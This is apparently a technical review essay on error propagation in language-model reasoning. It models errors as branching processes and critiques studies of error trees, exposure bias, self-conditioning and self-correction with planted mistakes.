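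In one worked example from the judge's instructions, a text gives the total for 6 chapters of 18 pages as 96 pages instead of 108, then gives the printing price as $9.60. The wrong page count scores 5.0 as the parent of the wrong price because the price is calculated directly from it. In another, a text gives the sum of 9 blue and 5 green marbles as 12, followed by the line "Let T = 12" and then a probability of green of 5/T. The wrong sum scores only 3.0 as a parent of the wrong probability because the line that defines T comes between them. A judge undecided between 3.9 and 4.0 must choose 3.9.

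The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four problem sets: AIME25 (a hard school mathematics competition), MATH500 (easier competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each cell gives the value for the first solution, then the average for later ones. The last column is calculated with the tree-size formula, R = 1 − 1/(mean tree size), and does not come from Jiang and colleagues.

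| Problems | Trees per solution | Errors per tree | Layers per tree | "Reproduction rate" | R from tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 6.9 / 8.1 | 7.1 / 8.4 | 4.9 / 5.7 | 0.084 / 0.126 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| MATH500 | 3.9 / 5.6 | 5.6 / 7.7 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 0.047 / 0.102 | 0.82 / 0.87 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 3.7 | 1.5 / 2.0 | 0.009 / 0.027 | 0.52 / 0.73 |
| GPQA | 4.2 / 6.1 | 5.1 / 7.6 | 3.4 / 4.9 | 0.052 / 0.107 | 0.80 / 0.87 |

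### Why the reported rate is not R

Jiang and colleagues calculate their rate by dividing each error's number of direct offspring by the error's "lifespan" and averaging the results. This rate measures how fast errors reproduce, whereas R is the average number of direct offspring per error, however long they take to appear. If R were 0.084, the average tree would contain 1/(1 − 0.084) = 1.09 errors, but the average tree on AIME25 contains 7.1.

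The paper equates lifespan with an error's depth in layers, but its figures do not fit that definition. On GSM8K, errors in first solutions average 0.52 offspring, 58 times the reported rate, but the trees average only 1.5 layers. Jiang and colleagues probably measured lifespan in much finer units, such as steps or tokens.

The reported rate increases proportionally more than R between first and later solutions. On AIME25 the rate is 50% higher in later solutions, while R rises from 0.86 to 0.88. On GSM8K the rate triples and R rises from 0.52 to 0.73. Every value of R in the table is below 1 because the tree-size formula always gives a value below 1. Trees that were still growing when a solution ended make the estimates too low.

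The comparison between first and later solutions may be biased. Jiang and colleagues calculate these statistics within each solution, so a wrong number carried over from the first solution may count as a new root in the second. That would inflate the number of trees in later solutions and make each tree look smaller than it is. First and later solutions may also cover different problems, since a model doesn't always produce a second solution. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that reasoning models do more checking after their first answer on easy problems than on hard ones. If Qwen3-8B behaves the same way, later solutions come disproportionately from easy problems, which would hide some of their extra errors.

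### How far to trust the judge

The evidence on whether language models can find errors in long reasoning is contradictory. Yang and colleagues had people review the labels that models gave to individual steps. The reviewers accepted 96.3% of the labels from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 66.8% of those from GPT-4o. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, had experts annotate 1,236 long traces and then tested whether models could find the wrong sections. A preview version of o1 found only 28% of them, and 31% of the sections it flagged were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, found 57%, and 37% of its flags were correct. Such judges also did worse on longer traces.

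Part of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Yang and colleagues' reviewers read o1's verdict and reasons before deciding, which makes agreement easier. Their 96.3% also includes all the correct steps that o1 accepted, whereas He and colleagues chose traces that probably contained errors. All these judges date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models would surely do better, but Jiang and colleagues' error counts depend on the o1-based method.

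If the judge missed errors at random, R would change only a little. False alarms could distort it more, because a correct step that the judge marks as wrong will often have no parent and no offspring, and each such single-step tree lowers the average tree size.

For the second stage, Jiang and colleagues compared the judge's parent scores with those of four experts on 500 pairs of errors. At the threshold of 4, the judge agreed with the experts' median score on 94% of pairs. A single expert agreed with the majority of the other three 93% of the time, so the judge did about as well as a single expert.

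But the judge compares each root with every earlier error, and one false match is enough to give the root a parent. If half of the judge's mistakes were false links and half were missed links, its published agreement figures (accuracy and F1 score) would imply that it links roughly 5% of unrelated pairs. A root preceded by 20 other errors would then have a more than 60% chance of being given a false parent. The real chance is probably much lower, because most of those 20 errors would be far away and easy to reject, and the instruction to prefer 3.9 makes false links less likely. Still, R depends heavily on the number of roots. The average first solution on AIME25 has about 49 errors in 6.9 trees. If the judge had wrongly given parents to half of the true roots, the correct R would be about 0.72 instead of 0.86.

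The nearest-parent rule affects the shape of the trees but leaves the number of roots, and so R, unchanged. Suppose a text repeats the wrong figure of 398 pencils in five later lines. All five could be offspring of the original mistake, but the judge may instead make each line the parent of the next. The trees look rather like chains, with 7.1 errors spread over 4.9 layers on AIME25. A rule that divides one error's offspring among its descendants will tend to hide super-spreaders, so these trees are a poor basis for estimating how much the number of offspring varies between errors.

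### Correcting the root or its descendants

Jiang and colleagues also intervened in traces from a set of mathematics and science problems. In one experiment they waited until a root had a child or grandchild, corrected only that descendant, and let the model continue. In 84% of cases, the nearest uncorrected ancestor caused at least one new error within the next 15 decoding steps.

In the other experiment, they saved the model's state once a small tree had formed and continued from that state twice, once with the root corrected and once without. Correcting the root left trees with 58% fewer errors and about half as many layers, and it cut the "reproduction rate" by 65%.

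The second experiment is more convincing because both continuations start from the same state. The 84% figure has no such comparison, so it is unclear how many of those new errors would have appeared if the experimenters had corrected nothing, or had corrected the ancestor as well. A correction could also be an inserted instruction, which might make a model more careful in general.

The results are consistent with the model using 398 whenever it needs the number of pencils, as long as the text still gives that number. Correcting the cost to $204 does not stop the model from dividing 398 by 12 in the next line.

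A root that stays active in this way fits a Galton–Watson process poorly. The formulas allow an error to have its offspring at widely separated times, but they don't allow some errors to be inherently more productive than others. If offspring appeared independently at random with an average of 0.86 per error, an error that had one child would be no more likely to have another, and at most 58% of the ancestors in the first experiment would have had a new child. The comparison is rough because the observed 84% comes from different problems, but it suggests that some errors are much more productive than others.

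If lines of errors were independent, correcting a root error would prevent its future offspring but have no effect on the lines its children had already started. If the model instead abandons the whole calculation, several lines end at once. An experimenter couldn't distinguish these cases from the size of the tree after a correction, and would have to count new errors that descend from the old children separately from those that descend directly from the root.

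### Real and fake corrections

An error can also persist after the model appears to correct it. Jiang and colleagues took errors from the first fifth of a trace, inserted prompts to tell Qwen3-8B that something was wrong, and sorted its reactions into three kinds. In a true correction, the model fixed the error. In a fake correction, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the wrong result. In a refusal, it denied the error or left it uncorrected.

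| Point at which the prompt appears | True correction | Fake correction | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| Later solutions | about 5% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

Fake corrections can distort measurements of R, because a judge that treats "let me fix that" as the end of an error's line would record an extinction even though the line continues. The judge has to check which value the next steps use.

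The probed errors all came from the start of the trace, so they were much further back by the time of a later solution. That distance alone could make them harder to repair, and the fall from 67% to about 5% therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model lost the ability to correct errors. The prompts also gave the model help it wouldn't normally have, so these shares don't measure how often it corrects itself without help.

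### A bound on wrong answers

Jiang and colleagues use the branching process to argue mathematically that the first solution is the best. Let r_t be the chance that step t of a solution with T steps contains a root error. Each generation takes at least one step, so a root at step t has room for at most T − t generations of descendants. This is the sense in which the process is truncated. The expected number of errors then satisfies

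E[errors] ≤ sum over all steps t of r_t × (1 + R + R² + … + R^(T−t))

An error need not affect the answer. If each one spoils the answer with probability at most κ, then adding up these probabilities gives

P(wrong answer) ≤ κ × (the sum above)

The right-hand side grows with the root rate, R and the length. Jiang and colleagues assume that none of the three is larger for the first solution than for later ones, so the first solution's bound is lower. They present this as theoretical support for the claim that the first solution is best.

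A solution with a smaller upper bound on its probability of being wrong does not necessarily have a smaller probability of being wrong. If the bounds are 0.4 for one solution and 0.6 for another, the true probabilities could be 0.35 and 0.2.

The bound is also too loose to be useful. Since κ must cover the most dangerous error in the text, such as a wrong number written as the final answer, it has to be close to 1. An average first solution on AIME25 has 49 errors, so the bound on the probability would be about 49, and it would drop below 1 only if κ were under about 2%. One could replace κ with the average danger per error, which is certainly small. But that average might be lower in later solutions, and then the order of the two bounds could reverse.

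The value of R is also a problem. Jiang and colleagues say that R captures their reproduction metric, but with R = 0.084 in the sum, the trees they counted are far larger than the supposed upper limit.

The danger per error is small. Qwen3-8B makes about 22 errors in an average first solution on MATH500, by the judge's count, yet it answers 95.9% of those problems correctly. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) helps explain this. It maps how the steps of a trace depend on each other and finds that most wrong steps are not used to derive the final answer, often because the model abandons the path they belong to. The result held when a different model annotated the traces. A reasoning trace can therefore have an R above 0.8 and still reach the correct answer, because R also counts errors on abandoned paths.

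### Is the first solution really the best?

The direct evidence is stronger than the bound. Among AIME25 traces in which the first and later solutions were not both correct, Qwen3-8B went from a right answer to a wrong one in 15.5% and from wrong to right in 5.4%. Both were wrong in the remaining 79.1%. *ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the state of a model's reasoning through long traces, also finds that between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a complete correct solution before the model tried again. In *First Try Matters*, by contrast, most later reflection confirmed the first answer, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%.

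Jiang and colleagues also tested how stable correct solutions are. They cut each one off between 10% and 80% of the way through and had the model finish it 100 times. First solutions led to a wrong answer in fewer than 1% of these continuations. Second solutions did so in 12.6% to 17.3% of them, wherever they made the cut.

This last detail counts against the explanation that errors accumulate with length. A cut at 10% leaves 4.5 times as much text to regenerate as a cut at 80%, so if new errors in the regenerated text caused the failures, early cuts should have produced far more failures. Whatever makes second solutions fragile seems to be present before the cut, either in the text or in the problem.

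### The proposed remedy

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, RED, tries to prevent root errors in the first solution and to stop the model before it writes later solutions. To prevent root errors, RED tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. In first solutions, the rate of root errors was 13 times as high where this uncertainty was large and fluctuating as where it was small and steady. Where it is large and fluctuating, RED computes which tokens the model would write after the words "No, I made a mistake." and makes them less likely. To decide when to stop, RED regularly interrupts the model with four differently worded requests for the final answer and samples 12 answers to each. It stops the reasoning once the same answer makes up at least 60% of the samples for every request.

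Across six models and five sets of problems, RED reduced the number of tokens by 38% to 70% and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.6 percentage points. Some of the gains in accuracy are very small. Qwen3-8B improved from 61.1% to 63.3% on the 30 problems of AIME25, which is two more correct answers out of 90 over three runs.

The trees also shrank. For the larger Qwen3-32B on AIME25, the average number of trees fell from 6.8 to 3.1, and their average size fell from 7.4 errors to 4.2. The "reproduction rate" fell by 68%, but the R implied by the tree sizes fell only from 0.86 to 0.76. RED also halved the length of the output, so some of this reduction may be due to there being less text in which errors could begin and multiply.

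Tables for MATH500 and GPQA cannot count as separate evidence for these results, although they appear to confirm them on other problems. Apart from rounding, all 60 tree measurements for MATH500 are 0.60 times the corresponding AIME25 figures, and all 60 for GPQA are 0.75 times those figures. Independent measurements of three models under five methods would not match so exactly. The Qwen3-8B figures used above to calculate R do not follow this pattern, but they come from the same study and need replication.

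A test of RED's two parts also casts doubt on how much harm later solutions do. When Jiang and colleagues used only the part that discards later solutions, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 61.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 47.8% to 48.0% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If a model's final answer comes from its later solutions, the shares of right and wrong answers reported for AIME25 imply that stopping after the first solution should raise accuracy much more, to about 65% and 55%.

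## Exposure bias and conditioning on past mistakes

An older line of research compares how well a model predicts the next token when the text so far is correct (teacher forcing) and when the model wrote that text itself (free running). This comparison doesn't require tracing each error to the earlier error that caused it. The size of the gap and how it grows with text length limit the possible values of R.

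### The quadratic bound

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, used a racing game as one of their tests. A good driver rarely leaves the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to get back onto it. A learner that drifts onto the grass will probably make more mistakes there because it has hardly seen that situation. Ross and Bagnell showed that, in the worst case, the total error can therefore grow with the square of the length of the task.

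Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied this result to language models. If ε is the average error rate per token under teacher forcing, then for a free-running text of T tokens

Tε ≤ expected number of errors ≤ T²ε

The lower limit holds if earlier errors have no effect on later tokens. The upper limit holds because the chance that a text contains any error is at most Tε, and at most T tokens can be wrong. With ε = 0.1%, a text of 100 tokens contains between 0.1 and 10 errors on average. For 1,000 tokens, the upper limit is 1,000 errors, which is uninformative because it equals the number of tokens.

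The Hawkes model relates these limits to R, although this connection appears in neither paper. The error rate stays at the base rate ν under teacher forcing and rises toward ν/(1 − R) in free running, so the excess levels off at R/(1 − R) times ν. If the excess keeps growing, either R is at least 1 or the influence of errors lasts about as long as the text.

| Growth of total errors with length | What could produce it | R |
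|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each error's influence ends well before the text does | Below 1 |
| Quadratic | Influence fades quickly, and each error causes one other on average | 1 |
| Quadratic | Each error slightly raises the error rate for the rest of the text | Grows with the remaining length, and may be far below 1 |
| Quadratic, until most texts have gone wrong | One error makes every later token wrong | 1, if each wrong token passes the error on to the next |
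| Exponential, until most tokens are bad | Each error soon causes more than one other | Above 1 |

A quadratic curve is therefore weak evidence about R. Exponential growth would be much stronger evidence, but it can only be temporary because errors cannot outnumber tokens. For the same reason, even a process with R above 1 stays within the quadratic bound.

### Translation from both ends

Machine translations into English tend to get worse toward the end of the sentence, and researchers used to blame accumulating errors. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* by training some models to write from left to right and others from right to left. They scored each half of the translated sentences with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. If accumulating errors caused the decline, both kinds of model should score lower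 on the half they write second.

It was not. In German-to-English translation, the left half scored 10.2 and the right half 8.4 when the model wrote from left to right. When it wrote from right to left, the left half was still ahead, by 9.4 to 7.8. Translations into German and Chinese had the same pattern, while in Japanese the right half was better in both directions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to grammar, because English tends to put the main subject first and the details after it, and Japanese does the opposite. (Linguists call such languages right-branching and left-branching, terms unrelated to branching processes.)

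Wu and colleagues then gave the models the preceding words from the human translation at every step, as in teacher forcing. Every score rose, and in nearly every comparison the half generated second gained more, so errors do propagate. The table shows how much of the gap between the halves using the human translation removed for the left-to-right models, with the last column calculated from the paper's scores.

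| Translation | Gap after the model's own words | Gap after the correct words | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 1.78 | 1.46 | 18% |
| English to German | 1.30 | 1.07 | 18% |
| English to Chinese | 1.50 | 0.56 | 63% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the literature had overstated error propagation. Their results support this conclusion better for the two German tasks than for the Chinese one. Even the shares they attribute to error propagation may be too high, since a valid wording that differs from the human translator's can lower the BLEU score for the rest of the sentence.

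### Two answers for open-ended text

Exposure bias should be worse in open-ended writing than in translation, where the source sentence helps the model recover from mistakes. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either real passages or passages it had written itself. Their first metric compares the quality and diversity of the next 20 words after each kind of passage. The second compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human writing, so for this test they used one model in place of the human writers and trained a smaller one on its output.

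Both metrics are ratios, with 1 meaning no exposure bias. The first stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 and the second between 1.00 and 1.03. Neither rose steadily as the passages grew from 20 to 60 words, and passages of 80 or 100 words gave similar results. Human raters scored the quality of the two kinds of continuation within 0.04 points of each other on a scale from 0 to 5. If we treat the second metric as a ratio of error rates, it equals 1/(1 − R), so R is at most about 0.03.

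He et al. also gave the model passages with the words in random order. This nearly doubled the deviation from the true probabilities, but the deviation shrank as the model generated more text. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps small errors from accumulating.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages for up to 512 tokens. As a stand-in for the ideal writer they used an "oracle", a copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia. The error at each token is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far GPT-2's probabilities are from the oracle's. Their main metric is the excess accumulated error:

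excess = (total error in free running − Tε)/(Tε)

The excess was 39% when GPT-2 sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities and 61% when it always took the most likely token. This excess grew almost linearly with length, so the total grew nearly quadratically. At 512 tokens, the measured totals were still only 1.2 to 1.7 times the teacher-forced error, far below the bound's upper limit of 512 times.

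The 39% excess was still growing; if it had leveled off, it would correspond to R = 0.28. If an error's influence never fades, a 39% excess over 512 tokens means that an error at the start has an average of about 0.6 offspring within those tokens, and that R exceeds 1 when more than about 800 tokens remain. Arora and colleagues' data therefore cannot distinguish a process in which R stays below 1 from one in which R exceeds 1 in longer texts.

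### Why the two studies disagree

Length explains much of the difference. If the average excess grows linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, the excess at any single position is twice the average up to that point. This gives 78% at token 512 but only about 9% at token 60, roughly where He and colleagues stopped. They found an excess of about 1% there, so something besides length must contribute to the difference.

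One possible explanation is the choice of reference. He et al. compared their model with the same kind of text it was trained on. Arora et al. compared GPT-2, which was trained on general web pages, with an oracle specialized in Wikipedia. A free-running GPT-2 can drift from an encyclopedia's style toward a blog's, which increases its divergence from the oracle even if it makes no mistake. The oracle may also score GPT-2's repetitive loops unreliably, since Wikipedia contains nothing like them.

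He and colleagues also used distance measures with a fixed maximum, whereas Arora and colleagues used KL divergence, which has none. A few very strange contexts can therefore dominate Arora and colleagues' average. The quadratic bound also does not strictly apply to their totals, because its derivation assumes that each error adds at most 1 to the total.

Both results are consistent with theory. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), ordinary next-token training has guarantees that do not worsen with text length if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. If no setting does, quality can decline as the text gets longer. No real model reproduces human writing exactly, so the first case is an idealization.

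### Measurements on newer models

Researchers now measure exposure bias mostly in small models that learn to imitate larger ones, where the larger model can serve as the oracle. *DistillLens* (2026), for instance, uses Arora and colleagues' excess error with only slight changes. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on solutions written by larger models. As the small model's own text got longer, its predictions moved further from those it would make in a context written by the larger model. But the larger model's predictions also shifted more and more when it was given the small model's text, so it is an unreliable oracle in the contexts where the comparison needs one.

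*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that, for a model that handles both images and text, the gap between accumulated error in free running and under teacher forcing widens with length. This would be evidence that errors compound only if the gap grew faster than linearly. At a constant R of 0.09, for example, every token would have the same 10% excess error, and the accumulated gap would grow linearly.

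Experiments that count flawless outputs have a similar problem. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models on repetitive tasks, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. In all 19 combinations of model and task, the chance of a perfect answer fell faster with length than the constant-rate formula predicts. Accuracy stayed high up to a length of between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and task, and then collapsed. Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones.

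However, a flawless output contains no errors that could have caused others, so what a model does after a mistake never affects the result. The collapse therefore shows that longer tasks raise the rate of fresh errors. For models that reason before answering, the hidden reasoning may contain errors that spread, but the experiment did not score it. *LongProc* (2025) also found that accuracy on most of its long tasks fell faster than a constant error rate would predict, which could be an effect of length alone.

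*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that error rates can rise without any earlier wrong output. In this account, small inaccuracies in a model's attention, the mechanism that selects relevant parts of the context, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token.

### Self-conditioning in a running sum

An experimenter has to vary either length or past mistakes while holding the other fixed to separate their effects. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds its value to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct totals are 88 and 57. The model must give each total without writing out any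 working.

Each turn is scored against the state the model holds, so it counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. This rule would also penalize a model for returning to the true total after an error. That can hardly have affected the later turns, because even much larger models failed to add more than six numbers at once without writing out intermediate steps.

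All but the smallest models got nearly every first turn right. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run after 15 turns, and the accuracy of individual turns fell as well. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Let e₁ be the error rate at the first turn and e(f) the rate at turn 100 when a fraction f of the earlier answers is wrong. The total increase splits into two parts:

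e(f) − e₁ = [e(0) − e₁] + [e(f) − e(0)]

The first bracket is the effect of a longer context, because an error-free history can do harm only through its length. The second is the effect of past mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Both brackets were positive in the smaller models.

The effect of length shrank as models grew, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy fell as the fraction of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models are better at continuing patterns in their context. This ability, useful when the context contains good examples, is harmful when the context contains the model's own mistakes.

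They also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They estimate, from written explanations of why agents failed, that 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resemble self-conditioning. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running sum, because an agent that keeps repeating a bad search may be conditioning on its mistakes or may face a task it cannot do.

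### Turning the slope into R

The curve e(f) is the same kind of function as g(f) in the urn model, where the chance of an error depends on the fraction of earlier ones. If it is a straight line,

e(f) = a + bf

then the slope b is the average number of offspring per error in a long text. The intercept a is the rate of fresh errors, including those due to length. In a made-up example, a model errs on 5% of turns after a clean history and on 25% when half the history is wrong. Its slope is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and left to itself it would settle at an error rate of 0.05/(1 − 0.4), or 8.3%.

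Sinha and colleagues plotted their accuracies at turn 100 but did not list them, so their results allow only a rough estimate of b, in two cases. For the Qwen3 models that reason before answering, the line is flat and b is close to 0. For the largest models that don't reason first, e(0) is close to 0, so b is roughly the error rate after a completely wrong history.

Like the estimate from tree sizes, this method has a built-in ceiling. The error rate cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points as f goes from 0 to 1, so the average slope cannot exceed 1. The slope can exceed 1 only on part of the curve. If the error rate rose from 5% to 65% as f went from 10% to 40%, the slope there would be 2, and a text could tip from a good state into a bad one. A straight line through the two ends of the curve would miss this. Closely spaced measurements at low f, where a normal text starts, are therefore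 the most useful.

Measurements at turn 100 alone also cannot show whether the fraction of errors matters or their number, because the two rise together when the length is fixed. One could separate them by placing the same ten errors in histories of 20 and 100 turns, and using error-free histories of the same lengths to subtract the effect of length. If the number matters, the urn model is wrong for this task.

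The mistakes were also not the model's own. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) recorded failed moves in the history of models playing simple games and measured how likely the models were to repeat them. A failed move became more likely if the model would never have chosen it, and less likely if the model would probably have made it anyway. Using invented errors may therefore overestimate how often a model repeats its own. The earlier evidence that models correct planted errors more readily than their own suggests a bias in the other direction, so it isn't clear whether a slope estimated from invented histories would be too high or too low.

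Much of the effect seems to be repetition. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions after showing them wrong answers. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context. With four options and one wrong answer shown, choosing at random among the three wrong options would repeat that mistake about 33% of the time. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

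### Thinking first and forgetting mistakes

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. They give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or the models may work out each turn afresh because the program deletes their earlier reasoning from the history. The models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which supports the second explanation.

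Gemma 3 models without this special training still self-conditioned when they reasoned step by step. This comparison is less clean, though, because the experimenters had to invent the faulty working in the history. Asking models to check their previous total before each turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled up its context window and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

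Thinking also protects a model less when the mistake concerns the problem it is currently solving. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), reasoning models saw a wrong draft before attempting the same problem, on tasks including the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Their new attempts tended to resemble the draft in structure, even when the model had explicitly judged the draft wrong. In those cases, some of Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and could even do better than without a draft. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b still did much worse than without one, so recognizing an error does not always stop it from having offspring.

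A simpler remedy is to remove old turns from the context. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer they kept, the longer it stayed accurate. This sets the memory kernel φ(k) to 0 beyond the window and so lowers R. It also shortens the context, which should itself reduce fresh errors, so the improvement can't be attributed to weaker self-conditioning alone. The method suits the running sum because the model needs only the last total and the dictionary. In the pencil problem, a short window could remove the question along with the mistake.

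Forgetting carries another risk for agents, because an error with effects outside the text can have offspring even after every trace of it has disappeared from the context. If an agent deletes the wrong file and the program then removes that step from its history, the file is still gone, but the agent has no record of why. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studies this situation and finds that cleaning the history makes matters worse. It also cites an earlier experiment in which agents that retried from a clean context repeated the failed call more than agents under any other treatment, and completed no more tasks.

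### A counter that stays wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) provides an independent check from October 2026. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records while its own answers stayed in the context. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and report any code it had seen before. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps).

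Serval then raised one count by 10, around step 100, and let the model continue. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong value when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. If we score each value against the true count, every wrong value has exactly one direct offspring, the next value. R is then 1, and this is the only case in which a process with R = 1 never dies out. R is 0 if we instead score each value against the model's own previous value, because every addition is correct. Sinha and colleagues score in this second way, so what they call self-conditioning is a separate effect that adds to this direct inheritance.

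The ledger also tests whether one kind of mistake leads to others. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, and on one of the two computers used, 63% of all lines had a wrong count. If wrong counts made the model treat the whole text as unreliable, it should also have made more mistakes in the codes and sums. On that computer, the error rate for codes and sums was 0.58% with the inserted text and 0.77% without it. On the other computer, the data are compatible with an increase of up to 62%, but from a base of under 0.5%. Even with an increase that large, each wrong count would cause fewer than 0.01 errors in the codes and sums. The test is somewhat lenient, because a count that is off by a constant still goes up by one each time and looks orderly.

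Serval found that, among steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rate of mistakes in recognizing repeated codes rose from about 0.1% before step 200 to about 1.2% after it, on both computers. Past mistakes cannot explain this increase, but there were only five late errors on each computer. The codes that had to be remembered over the longest distances also all came late, so the task itself had become harder.

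Reminders were the most effective remedy. When a line stating the last valid count came before every record, all 20 runs with the planted error returned to the true count, usually at the next step. The irrelevant text had caused errors in 15 of 20 runs without reminders, but with a reminder before every record, there were no counting errors over 200 steps. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. Of 15 runs, 5 never returned to the true count, 4 recovered for good, and most of the others recovered only for a while. The reminders came from a program that knew the correct count, and an ordinary user would have to get that count some other way.

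## Self-correction during generation

In self-correction, a model recovers from an error within the same generation, without outside help such as Serval's reminders. This lowers R because a corrected error stops causing others.

### How a correction lowers R

A correction can only prevent offspring that have not yet appeared, so its timing matters. Let φ(k) be the memory kernel of an error that stays uncorrected, and let S(k) be the chance that the error is still uncorrected when the model generates the k-th token after it. Then

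R = φ(1)S(1) + φ(2)S(2) + φ(3)S(3) + …

With the kernel that starts at 8 percentage points and shrinks by a tenth per token, R is 0.8 if the model never corrects an error. If it has a 10% chance of correcting the error at each token, R falls to 0.08/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.42, and the average total of an error and its descendants falls from 5 to 1.7. If the model always corrects the error but takes 20 tokens, R is still 0.70, because 88% of the offspring expected without correction have appeared by then.

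Epidemiologists have the same problem with contact tracing, which *Contact Tracing & Super-Spreaders in the Branching-Process Model* (2020) describes as a race between infection and detection. If one person infects many others at a single party, tracing comes too late to prevent those infections and helps mainly by finding the people infected there. Similarly, if a model immediately copies a wrong number into ten rows of a table, correcting the number prevents little, and the model also has to find and redo the ten rows. In the pencil problem, a model that recomputes 17 × 24 must still replace the cost of $199 and the share of 33.17 pencils.

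Corrections are useful even if R stays above 1. With Poisson offspring and R = 1.5, for example, 58% of root errors start cascades that never die out. If the model corrects one error in five before that error has any offspring, R falls to 1.2 and the share drops to 25%. Wick (2013), in *Stopping the SuperSpreader Epidemic*, makes the same point about isolating patients, and adds that the benefit shrinks only slowly as the number of offspring becomes more uneven.

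### Ignoring an error and correcting it

A model can also reach the right answer by ignoring an error. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the opening lines of models' solutions. One problem involves ice cream in cartons of 15 servings, which the altered text changed to 20. The model Nemo 12B then divided the 60 servings by 15 without mentioning the 20. The error had no offspring, but it remained in the text, where a later line could have used it.

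In another problem, the altered text gave a building 6 apartments per floor instead of 8, and therefore 90 apartments instead of 120. Llama 3.3 70B calculated that 67.5 of them were occupied, wrote that half an apartment makes no sense, went back to the question and corrected the total. By then the error had two generations of descendants, the total of 90 apartments and the 67.5 occupied ones.

The fake corrections that Jiang and colleagues found leave R unchanged, because the model keeps using the wrong result. A model can also correct an error without showing the correction in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore inserts errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning and scores the reasoning and the final answer separately.

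### One wrong step in a correct solution

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a single wrong step leads to a wrong answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic sign. On MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks), they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right.

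The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong, with each model's usual accuracy in brackets. The DeepSeek model was trained in step-by-step reasoning, and the other two are ordinary chat models.

| Problems | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
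| BBH | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Within each model, errors reached the answer less often on problems where the model was more accurate. This was also true of the DeepSeek model, which Jia and Mu describe as an exception. It was most accurate on MMLU, and errors propagated least there.

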